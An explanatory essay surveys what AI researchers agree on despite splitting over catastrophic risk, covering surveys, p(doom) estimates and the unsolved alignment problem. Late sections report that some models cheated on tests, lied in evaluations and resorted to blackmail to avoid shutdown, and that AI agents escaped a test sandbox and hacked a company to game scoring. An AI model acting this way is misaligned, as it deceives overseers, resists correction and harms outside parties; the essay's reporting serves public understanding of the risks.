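# What AI experts agree on despite their split over catastrophe

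## The expert split on catastrophe and what counts as agreement

Artificial intelligence (AI) researchers disagree about how likely advanced systems are to cause a catastrophe. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites estimates from both ends of the range: Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 99%, while Yann LeCun believes it is effectively zero. The dispute reached a wide public in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic and warned that AI firms were gambling with humanity's future. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems follow human values, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* A CNN wire story carried by Scripps News quoted people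 on both sides. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of a book on why superhuman AI would kill everyone, called extinction the most likely outcome. Eric Xing, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, and Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, replied that such forecasts lack testable evidence.

Many people on both sides nevertheless accept some or all of four narrower claims:

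1. The probability that AI causes a catastrophe is not negligible.
2. Nobody yet knows how to align future AI systems that surpass human abilities.
3. The capabilities of AI systems are advancing quickly.
4. The science of evaluating AI systems lags behind their use.

Sceptics can accept these claims because none of them implies that a catastrophe is likely. The agreement is not universal, since LeCun puts the chance of a catastrophe at effectively zero and rejects the claim about probability.

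A catastrophe means an outcome with mass deaths or comparable damage, though researchers set different thresholds. The much narrower term "existential catastrophe" means human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of humanity's power over its future. P(doom) is slang for a person's stated probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. These figures are often hard to compare because they cover different periods and outcomes. Hubinger's figure covers extinction within ten years, while Yampolskiy's, as Field cites it, has no end date.

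A capability is something an AI system can do, such as finding flaws in software or planning an experiment. Alignment is the task of getting a system to pursue what its developers or users intend, and misalignment is the failure to do so. Misuse is harm that people cause deliberately with AI. The same capability can lead to harm through either misuse or misalignment. A terrorist who asks an AI system for help with a deadly virus is misusing it. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, described to CNN a case of misalignment in which a much smarter system whose goal is to release the same virus tricks a human into building it. Xing's reply, that manufacture is delicate and law enforcement already controls the supply chains for such weapons, applies to both cases.

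### How shared premises lead to different conclusions

The argument for existential risk from misalignment has several steps, and people can agree on some of them while they disagree on others. A simple version has four links: developers build strong AGI (artificial general intelligence that can do virtually everything the best humans can do, as well or better, faster and more cheaply); the system is misaligned; safeguards fail to contain it; and the harm is irreversible. Each link gets a probability on the assumption that the earlier links have already come true, and the product is the risk from this one route:

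P(catastrophe) = P(built) × P(misaligned, if built) × P(safeguards fail, if misaligned) × P(irreversible, if safeguards fail)

The numbers below are invented. A and B give the same answers about strong AGI and misalignment, and different answers about safeguards and recovery.

| Link | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Developers build strong AGI | 80% | 80% |
| It is misaligned | 50% | 50% |
| Safeguards fail | 75% | 5% |
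| The harm is irreversible | 80% | 10% |
| **Product** | **24%** | **0.2%** |

Experts A and B both see a 40% chance that developers build a strong AGI that does not pursue the goals they intended. Both could sign a letter calling alignment an unsolved problem. Yet A's p(doom) is 120 times B's, because A thinks it 15 times as likely as B does that safeguards fail and 8 times as likely that the harm is then irreversible, and these gaps multiply.

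Two people can also report the same p(doom) for different reasons, and they may then react differently to the same news. Suppose that C gives strong AGI only a 20% chance, misalignment 50%, failed safeguards 40% and irreversible harm 5%. The product is 0.2%, the same as B's. If a company announced a strong AGI tomorrow and all three believed it, B's estimate would rise only to 0.25%, while C's would rise fivefold to 1% and A's would reach 30%.

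Real estimates of this form exist. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, used six conditional steps, all with a deadline of 2070:

- it becomes feasible to build highly capable systems that make plans and understand what power would do for them (65%);
- there are strong incentives to build them (80%);
- it is much harder to build versions that would not seek power in unintended ways than versions that would, but still look attractive to deploy (40%);
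- some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than $1 trillion of damage (65%);
- the problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power (40%);
- that loss amounts to an existential catastrophe (95%).

The product is about 5%. By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised the overall estimate to more than 10%.

Carlsmith also warned about the method. People judging a late step may fail to imagine that all the earlier ones have happened, and so may treat the steps as more independent than they are. Extra steps also tend to lower the result, because people hesitate to give any step a very high probability, and even ten steps at 90% each multiply to only 35%. And a catastrophe could happen without one of the steps, so the product is a lower bound. When Carlsmith used low and high guesses for the six steps, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%, so the method is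 better for showing where people disagree than for measuring the risk.

The public arguments divide along these lines. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2025) at Harvard, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor regard AI as a "normal" technology akin to electricity and object to treating it like a separate species, so their dispute with the concerned camp begins near the start of the chain. The philosophy paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) targets a step in the middle, the instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that agents with very different goals would all find power useful and so seek it. The paper argues that the leading defences of this thesis do not establish a version strong enough to support the fear of human disempowerment. This is more a reason to be less confident in that outcome than a reason to put its probability at zero,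 since a conclusion can be true without being proved. Khlaaf told CNN that operators safeguard nuclear facilities by keeping them off the public internet and building them to stricter engineering standards. Soares thinks such safeguards are beside the point because a system that could improve itself would find methods nobody had planned for.

The same pattern appears faintly in Field's data. Respondents rated statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The groups gave similar ratings to the statement that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, averaging 3.71 among safety researchers, 3.35 among academics and 3.36 in industry. Safety researchers averaged only 1.29 on the statement that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 2.93 among academics and 2.71 in industry. So the groups disagreed much more about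 whether anyone could stop the systems than about what the systems would be like. There were at most about ten safety researchers, though, so this is only a hint.

### Four kinds of evidence for agreement

Claims that "experts agree" rest on four kinds of evidence: the share of survey respondents who agree with a statement, convergence in a Delphi study, a statement signed by many people, and a joint study by people on opposing sides.

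Field emailed a survey to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and 111 answered. Of these, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. If the same people rated both statements, at least a fifth of them accepted both. These views are compatible, since someone can think a danger deserves researchers' attention and also think that others exaggerate it. Quoting only one of the percentages would therefore mislead readers about what the sample believed.

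Nonresponse is a larger problem. Even if all 111 respondents rated the statement about concern, 77% of them is about 85 people, or 8% of those Field emailed. The share among everybody invited could be anywhere from 8% to 98%. Both extremes are implausible, but the survey cannot narrow the range without outside information about the people who never replied. Some may have thought the topic silly, and others were probably busy. AI Impacts runs the largest surveys of AI researchers, and its *FAQ* defends them by pointing out that 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 reached the final page. This suggests that few sceptics gave up halfway, but it is not evidence about the people who never began.

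The wording of survey questions also matters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its question about extinction. AI Impacts replies that four versions of the question drew similar answers, with a median of 5% for three versions and 10% for the other. This is a good response to the charge that one phrase produced the result, but a weaker one to the objection that asking about extinction at all puts the idea into people's heads, because all four versions asked about it.

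Survey results can also depend on who is asked. In Field's survey, safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the statement that catastrophic risks are overstated, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for industry. A sample with more safety researchers would have shifted the overall average from mild agreement to clear disagreement. The finding that researchers should be concerned is sturdier, because all three groups averaged above 3.7 on that statement and no mixture of them would reverse the result.

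In a Delphi study, experts rate a set of items anonymously, see the others' ratings and reasons, and may then revise their own over several rounds. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. On who is vulnerable to AI risks and who is responsible for dealing with them, they counted a consensus only if at least 90% of ratings fell within one point of the median on a five-point scale and more than 60% fell on the median itself. Agreement reached this way is better evidence than a single vote, because the repeated rounds remove disagreements that came from misread definitions. It does not prove that the panel is right. Anonymity shields experts from the influence of famous names, but they still see where the majority stands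 and may move toward it.

Readers can also mistake an average for a consensus. For severity, Saeri and colleagues reported panel averages and did not apply their consensus test. For example, the panel's average estimate was a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities lead to a catastrophe by 2030 if current practices continue. Their threshold for catastrophe, which is far below extinction, was more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. The average would be 21.5% if every expert gave that answer, but also if a quarter answered 80% and the rest 2%. The 95% interval, from 16.9% to 26.4%, describes the uncertainty of the average, not how far apart the experts were. Saeri and colleagues say the experts diverged sharply on the probability of catastrophic outcomes.

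Their panel also differs from Field's sample by design. They defined experts as people who know how to identify, assess or address harms from AI, which leaves out most people who only build the systems. They let people nominate themselves, and 163 of the 826 experts whose invitations they could track took part. They acknowledge that volunteers for a study of AI risk may be more worried than the field at large. Panellists rated severity only in their own areas of expertise, where they may be even more worried.

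Someone who signs a public statement accepts its exact wording and must answer for it later, which a survey respondent need not do. In May 2023, many of the best-known figures in AI signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including some co-founders, asked the US government in a signed open letter to coordinate a global slowdown, the Los Angeles Times reported. But nobody knows how many people read these texts and declined to sign, or whether they disputed the claim, disliked the wording or did not want to appear beside the other signatories. The 2023 statement also gives no probability, so someone who puts the risk at 24% could sign it, and so could someone who puts it at 0.2% but thinks that even a small chance of extinction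 is worth a great effort to reduce.

Joint work by opponents is the hardest of the four to obtain and involves the fewest people. Each side has a motive to withhold agreement and can object when the other stretches a word, so a sentence both accept is unlikely to rest on a misunderstanding. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk, is a joint text by the teams behind *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid and dangerous progress, and *AI as Normal Technology*. Saeri and colleagues recommend studies by opposing experts for the disagreements that their own method could not resolve. But a handful of authors speak only for themselves, and people who agree to work with an opponent may be more moderate, or at least more patient, than the rest of their camp.

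### Agreement on what?

What people agree on matters as much as the evidence that they agree. They can agree on a fact, a probability, or an action, or agree that they do not know something, and agreement of one kind does not imply agreement of another.

Facts are the easiest thing for the two sides to agree on. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of about 700 AI agents at OpenAI hacked into another company. Sceptics of catastrophe can accept that this happened and still dispute what it means. Krueger, who heads Evitable, a nonprofit that works on risks to society from AI, told the Los Angeles Times that developers should stop AI now and not wait for more signs of growing capability. Optimists in the same article expect governments and companies to fix problems as they emerge, as they did with the Y2K bug.

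When people seem to agree on a probability, they have usually agreed only on a phrase. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% can both call it "not negligible", even though their estimates are far apart. No experiment can show which of them is right about an event that has never happened.

Experts may also agree on an admission of ignorance, such as "nobody knows how to align a superhuman system". Their agreement is good evidence that this is true, because people in the field would soon hear of a method that worked. But the admission is compatible with almost any forecast. One researcher concludes from it that developers should not build what they cannot control. Another accepts it without alarm, expecting engineers to learn as they go or doubting that such systems are near. A third, Xing, treats the lack of knowledge as a reason to distrust the warnings,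 arguing that policy needs a chain of physical, measurable evidence and that appeals to an unfathomable superintelligence do not provide one.

People can also agree on an action, or on who should take it, without sharing a forecast. The panel of Saeri and colleagues came close to this. For most of the 24 risks in the study, it reached consensus that developers of general-purpose AI bear a high or primary responsibility for addressing them, but its members remained far apart on the probability of catastrophe. As Saeri and colleagues note, responsibility is largely a question of values, and more data would not settle it. Agreement about responsibility is therefore not indirect evidence about the size of the risk.

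Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that contradictory worldviews can each look almost self-evident to the people who hold them. A policymaker who waits for one side to convert the other may therefore wait a long time. Suppose a minister must decide on rules for AI developers and can consult only A and B. Their estimates average about 12%, a figure neither of them believes. But both put the chance of a misaligned strong AGI at 40%, and both can tell her that their disagreement is about safeguards and recovery. She needs to know whether she can adopt the shared claims simply because experts on both sides hold them, and whether any policy follows from those claims while the experts still disagree about the overall risk.

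## Agreement that the probability of catastrophe is not negligible

Most AI researchers who answer surveys on the question put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 1% or more. The main evidence comes from AI Impacts, which has surveyed researchers who publish at leading AI venues four times since 2016. In its latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Skilled forecasters from outside the field give much lower figures, but even those are higher than the risks that safety regulators treat as negligible.

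### What AI researchers answered

AI Impacts writes to everyone it can reach who published at the chosen venues, whether or not they have shown interest in AI risk. For the latest round it sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at one of six venues in 2023, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio. It received 2,052 responses, about 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. AI Impacts does not mention risk in the invitations. In 2023 it gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and paid respondents about $50 so that people without strong views had a reason to take part.

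Each respondent gets one of three versions of the main question at random. The general version asks how likely it is that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". A second version adds a deadline of 100 years, and a third asks about the same outcome resulting from people's inability to control advanced AI. In December 2024, the median answer to the general version was 10% and the mean was 18.3%. Portfolio also pools the responses of the 1,489 people who answered any of the three versions. Of these, 51% put the probability at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

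*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The 1,321 who were asked the general version of the question about catastrophe gave a median probability of 10% and a mean of 16.2%. The median had doubled from 5% a year earlier, but this probably exaggerates how far opinion moved, since the mean rose by only about two points. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median can jump from 5% to 10% when a small share of respondents change their answers.

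In 2023, many optimists were also concerned about catastrophe. About 68% of survey respondents thought that machines able to outperform people at every task were more likely to lead to good outcomes than bad ones. Of these optimists, 48%, or about a third of the whole sample, still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

The same survey also shows how rough these numbers are. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% in the general version of the question and 10% in the version limited to losing control of AI. The second figure should not be higher, because loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause those outcomes. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual was inconsistent, but random assignment should have made the groups similar. The wording alone seems to have doubled the median.

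The 10% median covers both human extinction and disempowerment, and AI Impacts does not know how respondents divided their probability between the two. It sees some evidence that literal extinction received only a small part. The median for extinction alone can be no higher than 10% and may be far lower. People often leave out disempowerment when they summarize the result. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all".

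### How far the agreement reaches

The political commentator Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, looked at the spread of the December 2024 answers and concluded that the field cannot agree on anything. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, half gave 10% or less, and a quarter gave 25% or more. This is certainly no agreement on a number. It is fairly wide agreement on a minimum, though, as the shares above each threshold make clear:

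| Chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | Respondents who gave at least this much |
|---|---|
| 1% | about three-quarters or more |
| 10% | 51% |
| 25% | 26% |

A large majority of these researchers would therefore agree that the chance of catastrophe is at least 1 in 100, but almost three-quarters would disagree that it is at least 1 in 4.

The majority at 1% is slightly less certain than it looks. Katja Grace, who leads the survey, says she would not be surprised if many people who answered 0% or 1% meant tiny fractions of a percent. Some of the people in the top row may have done this. The half who answered 10% or more did not, since someone who means one in a million has no reason to write 10%.

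Nine in ten of the invited researchers did not respond, so the respondents may also differ from their colleagues. Three-quarters of respondents put the chance at 1% or more. If most of the researchers AI Impacts invited actually put it below 1%, that group must have been at most a third as likely to respond as everyone else. The biggest gap that AI Impacts reported between demographic groups in 2023 was much smaller, with women responding at 66% of the overall rate. A difference in opinion could discourage people from responding more than any demographic difference does, but the effect would have to be strong.

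Direct evidence also counts against the idea that worried people produced the result. In 2023 AI Impacts asked respondents how much they had thought about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and only 10.3% called it a particular interest. Those who had thought about it little or very little can hardly have taken part out of long-standing fear, yet their median answer was 5%, the same as the whole sample's. This test cannot detect sceptics who stayed away because they disapprove of such surveys. Of 12 people who told AI Impacts why they had declined in 2024, two objected to the effects they expected the research to have. Portfolio adds that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

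Accepting that the chance is at least 1% implies little about a researcher's other views. The same respondents were more worried about misinformation than about misaligned AI, and as many wanted AI to develop faster as wanted it to develop more slowly.

### Groups with higher and lower estimates

The highest group estimates come from people who work on preventing the catastrophe. In February 2026, 59 attendees of the Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of leading figures in AI safety and the study of existential risk, gave estimates before the event and agreed to have them shared. Their median for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and their mean was 34%. People take up this work and get invited to such meetings largely because they think the danger is great, so these estimates reflect the views of the concerned camp and are very weak evidence of what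 the wider field believes. Even in this group, the median respondent thought humanity would probably avoid such an outcome this century.

A Harvard audience illustrates how much self-selection can affect estimates. Before a public event on existential risk from AI, the audience answered a question adapted from the AI Impacts survey. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a mean answer of 50.5%, about three times the researchers' mean in 2023. Interviews with insiders have the same weakness. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* describes an interview series made by the nonprofit Palisade Research. In it, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about a half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more, which he considers absurdly high.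 Palisade acknowledges that its interviewees are not representative.

*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute, reports more cautious forecasts, made in May and June 2026 by a standing panel of AI experts and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record in forecasting contests). The institute defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, which today would mean over 800 million deaths. It asked about two scenarios. If AI progresses slowly and is still only a capable assistant in 2030, the median expert put the chance of such a catastrophe from AI at 0.08% by 2030, 1% by 2050 and 2% by 2100. If AI matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert's estimates were 1%, 5% and 10%. In this rapid scenario, the median expert gave a 15% chance of such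 a catastrophe from any cause by 2100, and attributed about two-thirds of that total risk to AI.

According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most of the same panel's earlier forecasts were for far less progress than the heads of AI companies predict. The panel's 10% estimate is therefore best read as a conditional warning from people who may well doubt that the condition will be met. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk by leaving society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to step in before one killed a tenth of humanity.

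This disagreement also affects how to interpret low estimates. A commenter on Hanania's essay observed that some optimistic forecasters surely expect governments to ban or restrict the technology. If someone gives 1% because they expect strict rules, their estimate is not a reason to do without those rules.

The lowest estimates from a large group come from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which included 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various dangers to humanity. Participants read background material and debated one another before making their final forecasts. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance that it kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period by then, figures that the campaign group PauseAI still quotes. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% and 2.13%, and debate did little to narrow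 the gap. Excluding seven people who answered exactly zero, the middle 90% of extinction estimates across all superforecasters and experts ranged from about one in a million to 37%.

| Who answered, and when | Harm from AI | Deadline | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment | None | 10% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | 2100 | 25% |
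| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is slow | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 2% |
| Expert panel, 2026, if progress is rapid | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2100 | 10% |
| AI experts in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament, 2022 | Extinction | 2100 | 0.38% |

The figures in the last column depend on which outcome each group was asked about as well as on how worried the group is, so they don't simply rank the groups by worry. In the tournament, the AI experts' median for the death of a tenth of humanity was four times their median for extinction. It is also unclear whether to trust the experts or the superforecasters more. The experts know the technology, but some entered the field because it frightened them. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within months or a few years,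 and nobody knows how well that skill carries over to forecasts for 2100.

Most of these answers also predate the summer of 2026, when AI agents at OpenAI attacked another company. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that people who fear an AI takeover now warn of one within the next few years, rather than perhaps a decade away, and that some former sceptics have partly changed their minds. It is hard to tell whether the wider field has moved too. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews polled 103 researchers who had written or contributed to AI papers. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that more than four in ten of them gave an AI catastrophe this century at least a 10% chance. That share is no higher than in the much larger survey from 2024. Only 7.8% found it not at all plausible that self-improving AI could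 pose a major risk to humanity within five years, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. But the poll was small, and "major risk" could mean something less than mass death.

### What counts as negligible

None of these groups had to say whether they considered the risk negligible. The answer depends on a convention about which risks people may ignore, and safety regulators have had to choose one. Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in a million as broadly acceptable and would not normally ask for further precautions. For members of the public, it treats a yearly risk above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable except in extraordinary circumstances. Between these two levels, whoever creates the risk must keep reducing it until the next measure would cost grossly more than it is worth.

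The superforecasters' median can be put on this scale. If a probability *P* is spread evenly over *n* years, the yearly probability is

*r* = 1 − (1 − *P*)^(1/*n*)

With *P* = 0.0038 and *n* = 78, the number of years from the end of 2022 to the end of 2100, *r* is about 0.000049, or 1 in 20,000. Because extinction kills everyone, this is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. It is about 49 times the level the British regulator considers broadly acceptable and about half the level it considers intolerable. The superforecasters are among the least worried people in any of these studies, but by this standard the creators of the risk they described would have to reduce it.

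The conclusion also holds for lower estimates. In 2025 the research group METR asked some superforecasters for their intuitive impression of the risk of extinction by 2100. Their median answer was 0.15%, or about 1 in 50,000 a year. The expert panel's estimate of 2% in the slow scenario is about a 1 in 3,700 chance of catastrophe a year. If the catastrophe killed only a tenth of humanity, each person's annual risk of dying in it would be about 1 in 37,000, still 27 times the regulator's threshold.

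An extinction risk below one in a million a year means a chance of less than about 0.008%, or 1 in 13,000, by 2100. At least one in twenty of the tournament's participants gave a lower estimate than that. LeCun's estimate may also be lower. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists it as less than 0.01%, which over the same 78 years could be above or below 0.008%.

The comparison has limits. Few people think the risk is the same every year. If it depends on strong AGI arriving, it is close to zero until then and much higher afterwards, so the average understates the risk in the later years. The regulator's thresholds also come from hazards such as chemical plants, for which engineers have records of failures, whereas the superforecasters' 0.38% is a judgment. And the thresholds apply to one person's risk of death, so they don't account for the scale of the loss. The same regulator suggests treating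 a single accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its chance exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. Extinction at 1 in 20,000 a year would be a quarter as likely as a 50-death accident at that limit, and would kill more than a hundred million times as many people.

A probability of 0.38% is not negligible as regulators use the word. A superforecaster could accept this arithmetic and still object to the convention because 0.38% is small compared with other problems, and that objection is reasonable to argue about.

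### The case for an estimate near zero

LeCun told TVW that the biggest danger from AI is a few organisations gaining control of it, because people will get most of their information through it. But he rejects the idea that the machines themselves will take over, and PauseAI summarises his estimate as less likely than an asteroid.

One argument for starting so low comes from forecasting practice. Good forecasters begin with a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past, and then adjust it. Humanity has never gone extinct, so *Red Teaming Existential Risk from AI* argues that any estimate should start from zero. But Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the strength of the evidence, so a forecaster who starts at exactly zero must stay there, even if an AI system has already begun to kill people. The argument better supports a low starting estimate above zero. Humans have survived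 for about 300,000 years, which is good evidence that natural dangers such as asteroids rarely wipe out a species like ours. It is much weaker evidence about machines smarter than people, because no such machines existed during that time.

In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Xing doubts the threat from engineered viruses, arguing that if making one that works were easy, drug design would be easy too. That is a good reason to consider extinction by engineered virus less likely. But to estimate the probability of catastrophe as near zero, a sceptic needs an equally good answer for every other route to extinction, and also for disempowerment, which does not require anyone to build a virus.

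### Whether anyone can put a number on it

Other critics object to estimating the probability at all. Khlaaf told Scripps News that "scientific claims require falsifiability precisely to avoid the nature of religious arguments". A forecast of a 10% chance of extinction within ten years fails this test, because humanity's survival would not disprove it and nobody would be left to check it after an extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, later regretted taking part in an AI Impacts survey. Van Erven complained to Scientific American that the questions named no mechanism for extinction and did not say what the imagined AI could do or when it would exist.

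Narayanan and Kapoor developed the objection in a 2024 essay, arguing that estimates of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy. An insurer can estimate the risk of a house fire from past fires, and an astronomer can calculate an asteroid's path from physics. Estimates of extinction by AI rest on personal judgment, because there are no past cases and no accepted theory. A forecaster's good record on other questions does not show that this judgment is reliable, because exaggerating the chance of very rare events barely affects the forecaster's score. Under a common scoring rule, the squared difference between forecast and outcome, saying 1% when the true chance is 0.01% worsens the score on average by about 0.0001 points on a scale from 0 to 1.

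Some evidence supports their case. When the organizers of the 2022 tournament first gave people examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then asked for answers in the form "1 in X", one group's estimates of the chance of extinction were almost a million times lower than when asked the usual way. AI Impacts replies that researchers have seen this effect only once, that people who mean a tiny fraction of a percent would write 0% or 1% and not 5%, and that respondents who have thought hard about the subject give similar or somewhat higher numbers than those who have not. These are good reasons to think the researchers' median is not a rounding error, but they do not show that it is accurate, and AI Impacts does not claim that it is. It calls the numbers rough estimates and says that urgent, dedicated analysis is often a better response than action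 based on the exact figures. On that point, its position is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's.

AI Impacts disagrees with them about what the guesses are useful for. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the surveys showed this was false, even if none of the forecasts are accurate. Policymakers also have to guess. A government that leaves AI companies alone is betting that the danger is small, even if it never writes down a probability. AI Impacts would rather such bets drew on thousands of informed guesses than on the unspoken guess of whoever is in office.

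Forecasts of disasters short of extinction can also partly meet the demand for testable claims. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an event caused by AI that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. The median expert gave this a 62% chance and, if it happens, a 50% chance of happening by 2035. These forecasts can be checked against events, but a good record on disasters of this size would not prove much about extinction, as Narayanan and Kapoor argue.

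Experts who are reluctant to put a number on the risk of catastrophe can still consider it significant. Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose work helped found modern AI, said that "nobody knows how to estimate" the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, but also that 10% did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reports that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher on OpenAI's board, speaks of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, a phrase that includes no percentage.

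Calling the risk negligible is a claim about probability. By the British standard, it means that the chance of extinction by 2100 is below about 1 in 13,000, and someone who thinks all such estimates are worthless has no basis for saying that. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, their argument counts against LeCun's 0.01% as much as against Hubinger's 10%.

Sceptics can fairly reply that nobody can rule out every imaginable disaster, and that a government that acted on each one it could not rule out would have no time for anything else. So the concerned camp still needs to give a positive reason to take this danger more seriously than others that nobody can measure. The survey results are one such reason, but only for people who think AI researchers' guesses are at least somewhat informative, and Khlaaf does not appear to think so. In any count of who accepts that the risk is more than negligible,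 Khlaaf, Narayanan and Kapoor should be listed as declining to answer, and a policymaker who cites them as evidence that the risk is tiny has misread them.

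## Agreement that aligning superhuman AI is unsolved

Researchers with very different views on catastrophe accept that nobody has yet shown how to align AI systems more capable than the people overseeing them. The broadest statement of this agreement is *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025). In April 2025, more than 100 participants from 11 countries met in Singapore to discuss a draft by Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and six other scientists. The contributors included people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta, the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, all speaking for themselves rather than their employers. They listed how to control systems that might strategically resist control as an open research problem, and warned that the leading techniques for overseeing such systems might not work on superhuman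 ones.

Commenting on a draft is a weaker commitment than signing each sentence, and people who attend an AI safety conference probably take the problem more seriously than most researchers do. But those who agreed come from competing companies and countries, and participants at a second meeting in May 2026 repeated the warning.

People who call alignment "unsolved" can mean three different things:

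1. Developers cannot reliably make today's systems behave as intended.
2. Nobody has shown that any method works on systems more capable than their overseers.
3. Developers may build such systems before anyone finds a method that works.

Researchers can accept one of these claims and reject another. One who expects superhuman AI in 70 years may agree that no method exists for aligning it, yet see no reason to worry about finding one in time. Another may think that today's chatbots behave well but fear that the methods used to make them do so will fail on their successors.

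### Today's systems

Developers have become better at aligning their systems since early 2025, though the results are still unreliable. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, described the change in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). Several models from early 2025 cheated on coding tests or lied in evaluations, and most of them would blackmail people to avoid a shutdown. Anthropic measures such behaviour mainly through automated auditing, in which one AI system tries to provoke the model under test into misbehaving in a scenario such as an imminent shutdown, and another grades the transcript. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well. Simple additions to the training data and rewards cut some kinds of misbehaviour to almost zero. *Alignment remains a hard,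 unsolved problem*, an essay adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, also describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned".

Both judgments come from inside a company that makes the models, and Leike calls the auditing very imperfect. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test. Leike thinks this accounts for little of Anthropic's progress. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) reports that Apollo Research, an outside tester, did not consider its test results for a later model, Claude 4.6, reliable evidence of alignment because the model remarked so often on being in a test.

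In July 2026, OpenAI agents hacked a company during a cybersecurity test. According to SMARTmania's account of an investigation by METR and Redwood Research, the agents broke out of their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the test awarded points so that they could trick it.

Many sceptics of catastrophe already regard AI as unreliable software, so they can agree that today's systems are not reliably aligned. They disagree with those who worry about catastrophe over whether this is evidence about future systems.

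### Why human feedback may stop working

The case for expecting trouble with future systems begins with how developers train current ones. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, has four steps:

1. The model produces several answers to the same request.
2. People rate the answers or choose the one they prefer.
3. Developers train a second model to predict these ratings, because people are too slow to judge millions of answers.
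4. Further training adjusts the first model so that it gives more of the answers with high predicted ratings.

Training rewards whatever people approve of, which matches what they want only if they can tell good work from bad. What people approve of can differ from what they want even on easy questions. The 2025 Singapore Consensus gives the example of a chatbot that learns to pander to users' opinions because users like hearing them.

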